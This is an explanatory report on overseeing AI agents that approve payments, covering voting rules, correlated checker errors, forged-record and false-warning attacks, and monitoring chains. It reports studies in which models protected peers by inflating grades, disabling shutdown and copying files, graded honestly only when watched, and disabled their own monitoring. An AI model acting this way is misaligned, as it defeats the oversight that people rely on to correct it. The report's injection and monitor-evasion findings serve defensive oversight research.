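Ghanem replies that what matters is whether this treasurer tends to miss the mistakes this executive makes, not whether people make the same mistakes as each other. The treasurer and executive have very different training, and there is some evidence that they fail differently. Inputs altered to fool a machine classifier affect people measurably only under severe time limits, and then much less than they affect the classifier.

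Some evidence counts against Ghanem's view, since language models learn from what people write and may share their biases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from three companies' models with those of people on a prediction website. Before ChatGPT appeared, people's biases across subjects such as economics and health already resembled the models', with a correlation of 0.87. That figure rests on only five subject categories, and the resemblance disappeared in a smaller set of later questions, so the result justifies measuring the treasurer's independence but little more.

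A treasurer who starts out independent can also lose that independence during review. If the screen shows "low risk, supplier confirmed" before the treasurer looks at anything, the treasurer may check whether the explanation sounds reasonable instead of whether the account is right. Ghanem predicts that people's misses overlap more with the machine's when they see its verdict first. Nobody has yet tested that prediction with the coincident-failure ratio, but it is consistent with the experiments in which people did better when they answered first.

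The software should therefore show the treasurer the payment order, the vendor register and the bank's reply, and record the treasurer's judgement before revealing the deputy's. The treasurer can still infer the deputy's judgement if the queue contains only payments the deputy has escalated, or only payments the deputy has approved and the treasurer must countersign. Mixing the two kinds in one unlabelled queue would remove this hint, but the treasurer would spend some time on payments that didn't need it.

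## Combining several verdicts into one decision

A company with more than one checker needs a rule for turning their verdicts into a single decision. If one checker approves the 400,000 euro payment and another blocks it, the rule determines whether the software at the gate releases the money.

### All must approve, or one is enough

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this problem in economic organisations. Reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the way an organisation connects its reviewers affects how those errors combine. A project needs every reviewer's approval in a *hierarchy*, but only one reviewer's approval in a *polyarchy*. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees and examines how large they should be and how much agreement they should require.

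Suppose that each checker approves 95% of good payments and 10% of bad ones, and that the checkers err independently. Suppose also that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, that an approved fraud costs 400,000 euros, and that blocking a good payment costs 200 euros in delay and staff time:

| Rule | Good payments approved | Bad payments approved | Cost per 1,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker decides | 95% | 10% | 50,000 euros |
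| Both of two must approve | 90.25% | 1% | 23,500 euros |
| Either of two can approve | 99.75% | 19% | 76,500 euros |
| Two of three must approve | 99.3% | 2.8% | 12,600 euros |
| All three must approve | 85.7% | 0.1% | 28,900 euros |

Requiring two checkers to both approve a payment stops most of the fraud that gets past one checker, but it nearly doubles the number of good payments blocked. Requiring approval from a majority of three checkers lets through less fraud and blocks fewer good payments than using one checker. With only two checkers, letting either one approve would be cheaper than requiring both if blocking a good payment cost more than about 760 euros.

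The table is too optimistic if the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose the second checker misses half of the bad payments that the first one missed. Then 5% of bad payments get past both, not 1%. Overlap on good payments has the opposite effect. If the second checker also blocks half of the good payments that the first one blocks, the two block 7.5% of good payments instead of 9.75%. When either checker can approve a payment alone, overlapping misses reduce the number of bad payments approved, but overlapping false blocks increase the number of good payments blocked.

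### How many votes to require

To choose a rule, a company therefore needs to know how much its checkers' errors overlap on good proposals and, separately, on bad ones. Li and Hai (2026) measured both in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing short programs, and telling true answers from common misconceptions.

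They treat each vote as the result of a hidden score:

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

Here W is a component that all the models share on a given case, and ε is specific to each model. A model approves if its score falls below a cutoff. When ρ is 0, the models err independently, and as ρ approaches 1, equally accurate models err on the same cases. For each pair of models, Li and Hai found the ρ that reproduced how often both approved the same cases, separately for good and bad cases.

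For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones, though the two values could differ for a particular pair of models. Asking the same model several times gave almost no new information, with a median ρ of 1.00.

Correlation limits how much adding checkers can help. If each checker misses 10% of bad proposals and ρ is 0.6, the model implies that a majority vote of infinitely many checkers would still approve 4.9% of them. If the checkers were independent, that share would fall to zero.

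Correlated errors can also make a unanimous vote less reassuring. If nine checkers mostly err together on bad proposals but separately on good ones, a good proposal will often lose a vote or two, while a bad one that fools some of the checkers may well fool all nine. Li and Hai construct an example in which nine approvals are weaker evidence that a proposal is good than eight approvals and one objection.

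To compare voting thresholds, they calculated the loss from each one:

loss = share of good proposals blocked + κ × share of bad proposals approved

The weight κ rises with how common bad proposals are and how much they cost relative to false blocks. In the payment example it is about 2. Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations on half of the cases, chose thresholds for several values of κ, and tested them on the other half:

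| How they chose the threshold | Average loss, multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| From costs and error rates, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| From costs, error rates and measured correlations | 50.77 |

Including the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but about four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for the costs and the individual error rates. A company that has never estimated what a false block costs should therefore do that first. Li and Hai calculate the loss at every possible threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest loss, which requires past cases with known answers. They give no simple rule for how correlation should move the threshold.

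### Several readers of one record

Adding more models helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how two statements relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of similar accuracy. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

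Models can fail together partly because they share evidence. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, count the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to decide a vote. If three of five reviewers must approve an action, and three of them read the same outdated data, that one fault could decide the vote, whichever models the reviewers use.

He and Yu prove that adding reviewers can't raise this number while three approvals are enough. To raise it, the company has to change the rule or give the reviewers different evidence. Their count is conservative, because a reviewer who reads a bad record may still notice that something is wrong.

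### Fooled into paying, fooled into blocking

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested what happens when AI checkers read different records. An agent proposed to pay a fictional supplier and attached a written justification. The invoice email, the vendor record in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's web portal showed the correct account and amount. Zanolini paired each of four small models, from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google, with each of these three sources, making twelve checkers. Each checker read its one source, the payment details and the justification.

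A checker can fail by approving a fraud or by blocking a correct payment. In a pilot study, Zanolini listed both kinds of failure together, which implied that no rule could stop every fraud and still pay every correct invoice. But the two kinds affected very different groups of checkers. Zanolini wrote new predictions and the criteria for judging them, then tested the predictions on 111,752 verdicts about new payments.

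Checkers approved frauds because of false information in their sources. A forged invoice could fool all four checkers that read it, but it did not affect the other eight. Checkers with different sources approved the same fraud in only about 0.1% of 3,120 fraud cases. Misleading justifications, which all twelve checkers read, did not reliably persuade any model to approve a fraud. Zanolini acknowledges that the instructions may explain part of this resistance, because they told each checker to compare the payment with its source field by field.

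Blocking a correct payment was much easier. A false warning in the justification could make a checker refuse regardless of which source it had read, and the most effective warnings stopped eight to ten of the twelve. Some models were much easier to mislead than others. Zanolini aimed 38 such warnings at one or two model families. All 38 made Mistral's model reject at least half of the correct payments they accompanied, while 17 had that effect on Alibaba's model and 9 on Meta's.

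Checkers failed together more often when they read the same source, but coming from the same model family had almost no relation to how often they did. For this task, giving one model three different records therefore protects better against a forged invoice than giving three different models the same invoice.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini's rule is to approve a payment only if the checkers that approve it have read at least two sources between them. The number of approvals doesn't otherwise matter.

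A simple vote has trouble with these two kinds of attack. One forged source can produce four approvals for a fraud, so the company has to require at least five. But a false warning can leave a correct payment with only two to four approvals, so that threshold would block it. The two-source rule requires only two approvals, but they must come from readers of different records, so four approvals from readers of the invoice are not enough.

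Zanolini tuned the voting rules on half of the attacks and compared all the rules on the other half:

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Vote weighted by each checker's past accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| At least 7 of 12 approve | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

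The weighted vote, the best of the rules that count votes, approved as many frauds as the two-source rule but blocked about eight times as many correct payments. These rates would be lower in ordinary use because the test contained many attacks. The two-source rule's advantage shrank from 6.5 percentage points to between 3.6 and 5.3 when the test attacks targeted a model family that Zanolini had left out of the tuning.

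A fraud can still pass the two-source rule if a forged record fools the checkers that read it and a checker with another record makes an unrelated mistake. Zanolini tried a stricter version that requires at least two approvals to remain after the approvals from any one source are removed. It approved no frauds in the test but blocked 13.2% of correct payments. Zanolini counts an escalation as a block, so a company could send these payments to its treasurer instead of refusing them.

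Stronger models make the choice of rule less important. Zanolini ran a smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Forged records fooled these models too, but only the copies that read them, and the misleading justifications never changed a verdict. For Opus and Astra, an ordinary vote that needed approvals from two sources worked as well as the two-source rule. Requiring every checker to approve still blocked 31% of correct payments, because a forged record makes the checker that reads it refuse.

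Opus refused 30% of correct payments when a line in the invoice email looked like a sign of tampering, even though it reported that every field matched. Only checkers that read the suspicious record refuse for this reason. Suppose a fixed-rule program uses the vendor record to approve a payment, while two AI checkers read the invoice and the portal and each refuse 30% of the time. If their refusals are independent, the two-source rule still pays 91% of correct invoices, compared with 49% when all three must approve.

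### The warning that left two approvers

The two-source rule can pay a correct invoice only if the checkers that resist a false warning have read at least two sources. Zanolini predicted that this would hold for every attack in the main test, but one warning broke it. This is how the twelve checkers responded to that warning on most of the correct payments it accompanied:

| Model | Invoice email | Vendor record | Supplier's portal |
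|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Block | Block | Block |
| Mistral AI | Block | Block | Block |
| Alibaba | Approve | Block | Block |
| Google | Approve | Block | Block |

The two checkers that still approved the correct payment both read the invoice. If a thief forged an invoice, the same two could approve the fraud while the other ten blocked it. The gate would then receive identical verdicts for the correct payment and the theft, so any rule for combining verdicts that allowed the correct payment would also allow the theft. Zanolini reported that the twelve checkers failed the worst-case test under the criteria set in advance.

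Zanolini had also planned a test with a thirteenth checker, a fixed-rule program that compares the payment with the vendor record. The warning had no effect on the program, which approved the correct payment. Its approval meant that the approvers had read two sources. In a simple majority vote, it would have been one approval against ten blocks. With the program included, the two-source rule could handle every attack in the main test and blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

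A forged vendor record would still cause the program to give a wrong verdict. To withstand an attacker who forged one record and persuaded every AI checker at once, the company would need three such programs, each using a separate record, so that two could still approve a correct payment.

Hiding the justification from the checkers is a defence that takes fewer resources. When Zanolini did this, the false warnings lost nearly all their effect. Anthropic already withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer in Claude Code. A warning can also appear in an invoice or a web page, but then only the checkers that read that record see it.

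### Which record each checker should read

For the 400,000 euro invoice, the company could divide the records among three checkers. If the vendor register still holds the old account number, they should respond like this:

| Checker | Record | The supplier changed banks | A thief wrote the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI checker | Invoice and email | Approve | Approve |
| Fixed-rule program | Vendor register | Block | Block |
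| Fixed-rule program | Supplier's portal | Approve | Block |

The two-source rule gives the right answer in both situations, but the decision depends entirely on the portal, because in both the invoice supports the payment and the register counts against it. A thief who controls the supplier's mailbox may also be able to reset the portal password and change the account number there. For a payment this large, the company should treat the email and the portal as one source and use the treasurer's phone call as the second.

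If the executive has already copied the new account number from the email into the register, the register only repeats the email and shouldn't count as a second source. Each register entry therefore needs a record of where it came from.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, generalize this by counting how many separate parties an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the support for a fact. Of the 450 software packages they checked, 16% seemed to have three independent records of where their code came from. Two of the three records depended on the same company, GitHub, so no package had three independent ones.

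Their rule for a fact with several sources accepts a value if at most k sources disagree with it and no other value meets that test, where k is the number of sources an attacker might control. The rule can identify the correct value only if there are more than 2k sources. With two sources and one possible forgery, the gate can detect a disagreement but can't determine which source is right.

In a test of five current models, one of five payment documents contained a malicious instruction. Four of the models followed it, proposing a wrong payment in 72 to 100% of attacks when they read all the documents together. When the models read each document separately and the rule combined the results, no wrong payment got through.

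Pandey and colleagues make an exception for the payee's account number, because often only one party states it. They require the bank's name check to match and the account to be on a list the company approved when it took on the supplier. A supplier's new account isn't on the list, so the payment goes to a person. Every honest change of bank therefore requires a phone call, which seems reasonable when 400,000 euros are at stake.

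Which checkers are programs also matters. Suppose all three records should agree, but a program checks only the register and AI checkers read the other two. A false warning could persuade both AI checkers to block a correct payment, leaving the program as the only approver. The same could happen with a fraud if someone forged the register entry. As with the twelve checkers, the gate couldn't tell the two cases apart. If programs checked both the register and the portal, a correct payment would still get two approvals despite any single forgery or false warning, and a fraud would get at most one.

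Zanolini concedes that if every record were a neat table, three programs could do this task without AI checkers. But an invoice is an email and a portal is a web page, so even finding the amount may take a model that can read. A program also can't judge whether the invoice is plausible.

### When there is no second record

Many facts have only one source. Pandey and colleagues found that, of 70,966 people, companies and other entities under sanctions, only about a quarter appeared on the lists of two or more authorities, and about 15% on three or more. Even these figures may overstate how often sources independently agree, since some authorities copy each other's decisions.

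Matching records also don't show that a company should make a payment. The invoice may be a duplicate, or a dishonest employee may have ordered goods that nobody needs. Zanolini's experiment assumes that the request itself is legitimate, so it can't show how well the rule would handle these cases.

The two-source rule is for facts, such as whether an account number matches, and Zanolini did not test it on matters of judgement. If the executive proposes to move all the company's cash out of a bank rumoured to be failing, the checkers cannot look up the right answer in a register. Five news reports may repeat one rumour, and competent checkers who read the same accurate reports may still disagree. The company could instead use a vote and set the threshold by cost, as Li and Hai do, but it would have few past bank failures from which to estimate its checkers' error rates.

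## Who checks the checker

Every rule for combining verdicts assumes that the checkers work properly. A deputy might stop consulting the vendor register after a faulty update, or be too lenient with the executive. The company could appoint a second AI system to check the deputy, but that system could fail in the same ways and would seem to need a third.

In his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traces the problem to the Roman poet Juvenal. If every guardian needs a guardian, the chain never ends, and Hurwicz remarks that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available".

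### When silence pays

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) explains when a supervisor gains by hiding what it saw. In the paper's model, an owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker. When the task happens to be easy, the worker would like to work slowly and claim that it was hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how hard the task really was, and it can hide this proof but can't forge it.

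Nobody wants to hide proof that the task was hard, because it helps the worker. But if the supervisor finds proof that the task was easy, reporting it would cost the worker money, and the worker will pay the supervisor up to that amount to stay silent. The owner therefore has to reward the supervisor for such reports by at least as much as the worker would pay.

Hurwicz adds that people can break the rules of the arrangement. A deputy that earns a good score for correct verdicts may have no reason to give a wrong one, but it could still raise its score by altering the record. Enforcement succeeds only if breaking the rules is less attractive than following them.

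Hurwicz still thought the chain could end. Some guardians are honest, and voters can throw out officials who tolerate corruption. A parking lot that slashes the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit needs no guard. Three guards can also form a circle, in which the first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. In one of Hurwicz's examples, agency members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors until senior judicial officials ran a sting operation, which advanced the officials' careers.

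*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) is less optimistic. In its model, each monitor can investigate the previous one's accusation, and neighbours in the chain can make private deals. Suppose a monitor earns 100 euros for an accusation, and the next monitor catches a false one 80% of the time. The fine for a false accusation must then be at least 125 euros to keep lying from being profitable. But a monitor who faces that fine would pay up to 125 euros for silence, so the next monitor's reward for exposing the lie must be at least that large. By the same calculation, the next fine must be at least 156 euros. The reward exceeds 900 euros after ten steps along the chain.

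No budget can keep up with that growth. Once one monitor has no reason to investigate, the previous one can lie safely, and the failure spreads back to the start of the chain. Strulovici also doubts that a circle of guards would work, because each guard indirectly influences its own guard.

The proof assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that neighbours can bargain. A company can make bargaining harder by limiting what the executive and deputy can say to each other. Training might give a deputy something like an ethical motive, but the company would need evidence that the training had worked.

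### What stands in for a bribe

An AI deputy may approve an AI executive's improper actions without being bribed. If training rewards both systems for settled invoices, the deputy gains by approving a doubtful payment. Two copies of a model with the same hidden aim would already have a reason to cooperate. A deputy might also be reluctant to get another system into trouble.

The best evidence concerns AI checkers' reluctance to act against another model. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done faithfully. In some tasks, a "critic" model had to grade the other model's work, and a low grade meant shutdown. Nobody told the models to protect the other model, yet all eight sometimes did so by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown process or copying the other model's files to safety. They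 did this more often for models they had a record of cooperating well with, at rates of up to 99%.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that some AI critics graded honestly when they thought people were watching but adjusted the scores when they thought nobody was. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much easier for a company to handle because the company knows about it. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team doesn't know why the models behave this way.

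A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, retested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as they protected the AI system. This makes loyalty among AI systems an unlikely explanation, but verdicts softened out of sympathy are still unreliable.

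The experiments are weak evidence that a deputy would approve a theft, because grading another model whose survival depends on the grade is different from checking an account number. But they are a good reason not to tell the deputy what a block would mean for the executive. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding models' identities from an AI supervisor. If models protect people as readily as they protect other models, hiding the record of past cooperation may matter more.

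*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests using overseers that have no stake in the main reward, like a regulator that doesn't share in a firm's profits. For the finance department, this means never scoring the deputy on how many invoices get paid. The paper also suggests checking outcomes for suspiciously stable patterns and messages for hidden signals.

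Warning AI systems that they are being monitored seems to do little to prevent collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), such warnings generally reduced collusion only marginally. In one condition, agents colluded significantly more after learning that their thoughts would be monitored.

Agents have also cooperated against the rules outside planned experiments. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another helped each other during a security incident in July. But a checker can give a bad verdict without cooperating with the system it checks. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model's leniency towards its own actions has consequences similar to collusion, even in systems that aren't scheming.

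### A chain of weaker overseers

Some researchers hope to address the regress with *nested oversight*, in which a weak system that people trust oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger system is then trusted to oversee an even stronger one.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a ladder would hold. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. Each model received one rating as overseer and another as opponent, on the Elo scale that chess uses. The overseer's chance of winning is:

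p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Here G is the overseer's rating in the game and H is the opponent's. If the opponent's rating is 400 points higher, the overseer wins one game in eleven.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, and then levels off. The slope of the line can differ between overseers and opponents.

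A chain divides the gap in general ability into n equal steps. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Smaller steps make each win more likely, but they add more places to fail. Suppose the gap is 400 points and each point of general ability adds one point of skill to both roles. The best number of steps then depends on who has the advantage when overseer and opponent are equally capable:

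| Steps in the chain | Neither side has an advantage | The overseer has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |

A ladder helps only in the second case, and only a little. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when the slopes are equal and neither side has an advantage.

For their four games, they calculated the success rate at a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game:

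| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is much higher than the others, but barely better than guessing, since a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap grows. Failures can also accumulate across generations of models. If each generation needed its own chain and each chain had a 10% chance of failing, at least one failure would be more likely than not by the seventh.

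The games leave out a lot. The researchers measured only single steps, then assumed that the steps in a chain succeed or fail independently and that ratings keep rising along the fitted lines. They told the opponents to deceive instead of training them to, and the flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. The debaters always argued against each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge. None of the overseers could consult anything like a vendor register or a treasurer.

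The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well a deputy would check payments. The comparison between games is more useful because it shows that task design matters. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. A company should look for tasks where greater ability favours the checker, as in Debate, and it can help the deputy check invoices by giving it records that the executive can't edit.

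### Planted tests

A company can also test the checker directly by inserting bad payments among the real ones and counting how many of the bad ones it approves. The software has to cancel these *planted tests* after the verdict so that no money is paid out.

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, explains why this works on people. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. If she pays him only for reporting a mismatch, or only for reporting none, he'll give that report without looking. A flat wage gives him no reason to look either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to know which report she'll pay for.

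American airport security does something similar when it superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens.

Correct verdicts on rare tests need larger rewards. If 1% of payments are planted bad payments and every correct verdict earns the same reward, a deputy that approves everything gets 99% of the maximum score. In Rahman's scheme, the reward for each kind of case is inversely proportional to its frequency, so a correct verdict on a plant would earn 99 times as much as one on an ordinary payment. The average score then equals the share of plants caught plus the share of good payments approved. A deputy that approves everything or blocks everything scores 1, and a perfect deputy scores 2.

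Ann's scheme is flawed because Bob loses his pay if he reports a waiter who steals from the till on a night when Ann doesn't. A company that treated every unplanted payment as good would likewise penalise its deputy for catching real thieves. The company should score the deputy only on payments it has confirmed to be good or fraudulent.

Rahman also concedes that collusion defeats the scheme, since anyone who knows which cases are tests can tell the monitor. The executive therefore shouldn't know which payments are tests.

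The number of tests limits what a company can conclude from a perfect score. If the deputy's true miss rate were 1%, the chance that it would catch all 300 of 300 plants would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A perfect score on 300 tests therefore gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation for this limit is 3 divided by the number of tests:

| Planted tests, all caught | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
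|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

These limits apply only to cases like the planted ones. Suppose all 300 planted cases are forged emails about new bank details, and the deputy misses 1% of such frauds. If a fifth of real frauds are of other kinds, such as invoices for goods that never arrived, and the deputy misses 60% of those, it misses 12.8% of all frauds. Three hundred copies of one forged email with different names also provide much less evidence than 300 separate tests, because a deputy that catches one copy will probably catch them all.

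The deputy also must not be able to tell planted frauds from real ones. Some of the critics in Potter and colleagues' experiments behaved well only when they thought people were watching, and a deputy like that could catch every planted fraud and still approve real ones. Copying the format, timing and amounts of real payments makes planted frauds harder to recognise, but a deputy that catches them all may still have recognised them as tests.

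### Random audits

An audit avoids that problem because it examines real payments after the deputy has approved them. It can also find frauds that nobody thought to plant. The drawback is that bad approvals are rare.

In the earlier illustration, the deputy approved about 712 requests out of every 10,000 actions, and an average of 0.5 of those approvals were harmful. An auditor who picked approvals at random would have to examine about 1,400, on average, to find a harmful one. At ten minutes each, that would take nearly 240 hours.

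An audit of 300 approvals that finds no bad ones is therefore weak evidence that the deputy catches harmful requests. It shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of approvals are bad, and 1% of the 712 approvals in the illustration is about seven. The illustration had only five harmful requests, so a deputy that approved all five would still be below that limit.

Auditors can do better by concentrating on large payments and new accounts, where missing a problem costs the most. They still need to check a small random sample of everything else, or an executive could learn which payments nobody examines.

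Audits deter people partly because people fear getting caught. Since warnings about monitoring had so little effect on AI agents, a company shouldn't count on deterrence. The benefit of an audit comes from what the company does with the result, such as replacing the deputy or correcting its instructions.

### Where the chain can stop

Hurwicz's circle of guards could be applied to AI by having the deputy check the executive, a second deputy check the first, and the executive check the second. But this would give the executive some influence over its own overseers, which is what worried Strulovici. It would be safer for the two deputies to recheck a sample of each other's approvals and send disagreements to the treasurer. That would expose a deputy that had stopped reading the register, but not a mistake that both deputies make.

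The tyre-slashing exit corresponds to a fixed-rule program. Suppose a program refuses to send more than 500,000 euros a day to accounts that the company has used for less than thirty days. The program is short enough that an engineer can prove it works as intended. Even if the executive and the deputy worked together, they could lose at most 500,000 euros a day through new accounts. Someone still has to make sure that neither AI system can change the dates the program relies on, but it is possible to finish checking one short program and one protected record.

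People decide whatever the program can't. Their stake in the outcome justifies this role better than their accuracy does, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Under Fama and Jensen's theory, the owners bear the loss and so have a reason to care whether the checker works. Their task is to read the test and audit results and stop the system when the results are bad.

Whoever has the legal power to remove a deputy also needs a technical way to do it. Some of the critics in Potter and colleagues' experiments prevented a shutdown by changing a setting in a file. The treasurer's off switch should therefore be somewhere neither AI system can reach, such as at the bank, which can cancel the executive's access to the account.

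People also need to know when to use the switch, and recent evidence on that is discouraging. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026). The same month, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that frontier models are getting harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

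### Examiners from outside

A company that buys an AI checker can test it on invoices but can't inspect the laboratory that made it. The laboratory can inspect its own work, but it has a conflict of interest because it sells the checker. Giving outside examiners access to the laboratory is an attempt to address both problems.

Outside reviewers began with short visits. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. To examine the July incident at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's premises.

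Longer arrangements followed. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

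| Arrangement | Access | What the examiners can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation at OpenAI | Six days on site; more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts | Their own report, from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Their own reports; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

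Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Redactions are the obvious weakness, because the most important finding may also be the most confidential. METR partly addresses this by stating at the top of a report whether the redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. In both the pilot report and the incident report, it states that they did not, except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to take the laboratory's word for what is missing. METR went a little further in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an Anthropic risk report. It read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and tried to indicate where non-public evidence informed its conclusions.

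The incident report also shows how much an examiner depends on the company being examined. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts and commented on the draft. The investigators changed some of the draft's emphasis and tone in response. They had no mandate to confirm OpenAI's own account.

Comparing these reviewers to bank examiners therefore overstates their authority, because a bank can't decline its examiners and METR works at Anthropic by agreement. At OpenAI, a problem that falls outside all four agreed scopes may go unexamined. Even so, an examiner who can read internal records and publish without a veto can catch problems that no customer could.

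Such reports can help the finance department choose which developer's model to use as a deputy. They can't show whether the installed deputy checks the vendor register before it approves a payment of 400,000 euros, so the company still has to plant its own tests.

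## Who appoints, overrules and removes the checker

Planted tests and outside reports help only if someone can act on the results, so it matters who has power over the deputy. Suppose a finance director runs the AI executive and earns a bonus for paying suppliers on time. If the director also chooses the deputy, writes its instructions and can replace it, the deputy can block the 400,000 euro payment only as long as the director tolerates it. Even to an honest director, switching to a more lenient model after a month of supplier complaints would look like routine maintenance.

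In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire Archibald Cox, a special prosecutor who was demanding Nixon's tapes. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the third in line fired Cox. Public anger then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, who got the tapes. A finance director who replaces one AI checker with another is unlikely to face resignations or an outcry.

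### Six powers to assign

Fama and Jensen's rule that nobody should both manage and control the same decision therefore has to extend to control over the deputy itself:

| Power | Risk if the finance director holds it | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment, including the deputy's instructions | The director picks a model that rarely objects | The board's audit committee chooses the model and approves its instructions |
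| Access to evidence | The director cuts off the vendor register to save time | The deputy reads the register and the bank's reply directly |
| Veto | The director sets the gate to treat a block as advice | The gate holds the order until someone with authority releases it |
| Override | The director releases whatever the deputy blocks | Someone who gains nothing from the payment decides and records the reason |
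| Emergency use | Every late invoice becomes an emergency | A named person can skip the gate for listed dangers, and an auditor reviews each use |
| Removal | The director replaces the deputy after an unwelcome verdict | Only the audit committee can replace it |

### Congress as the appointing authority

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes taking the power to appoint the checker away from the US president in the most dangerous areas of government. O'Keefe argues that the president's own workforce is an important check, because soldiers and civil servants must obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections, whereas AI systems that replaced them could be perfectly obedient.

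The procedure would work like this:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", where the law forbids AI by default. O'Keefe's candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. The president submits a detailed proposal for one system, with its test results, safeguards, permitted uses and authorised users.
3. After negotiations, Congress votes on an ordinary bill that allows that deployment.
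4. The ban still applies to every other system. Officials who wilfully break it, and vendors who wilfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.

Testing and narrow AI systems would have standing approval. Congress could let an agency improve an approved system's security but not adapt it to riskier uses, and could set the approval to expire.

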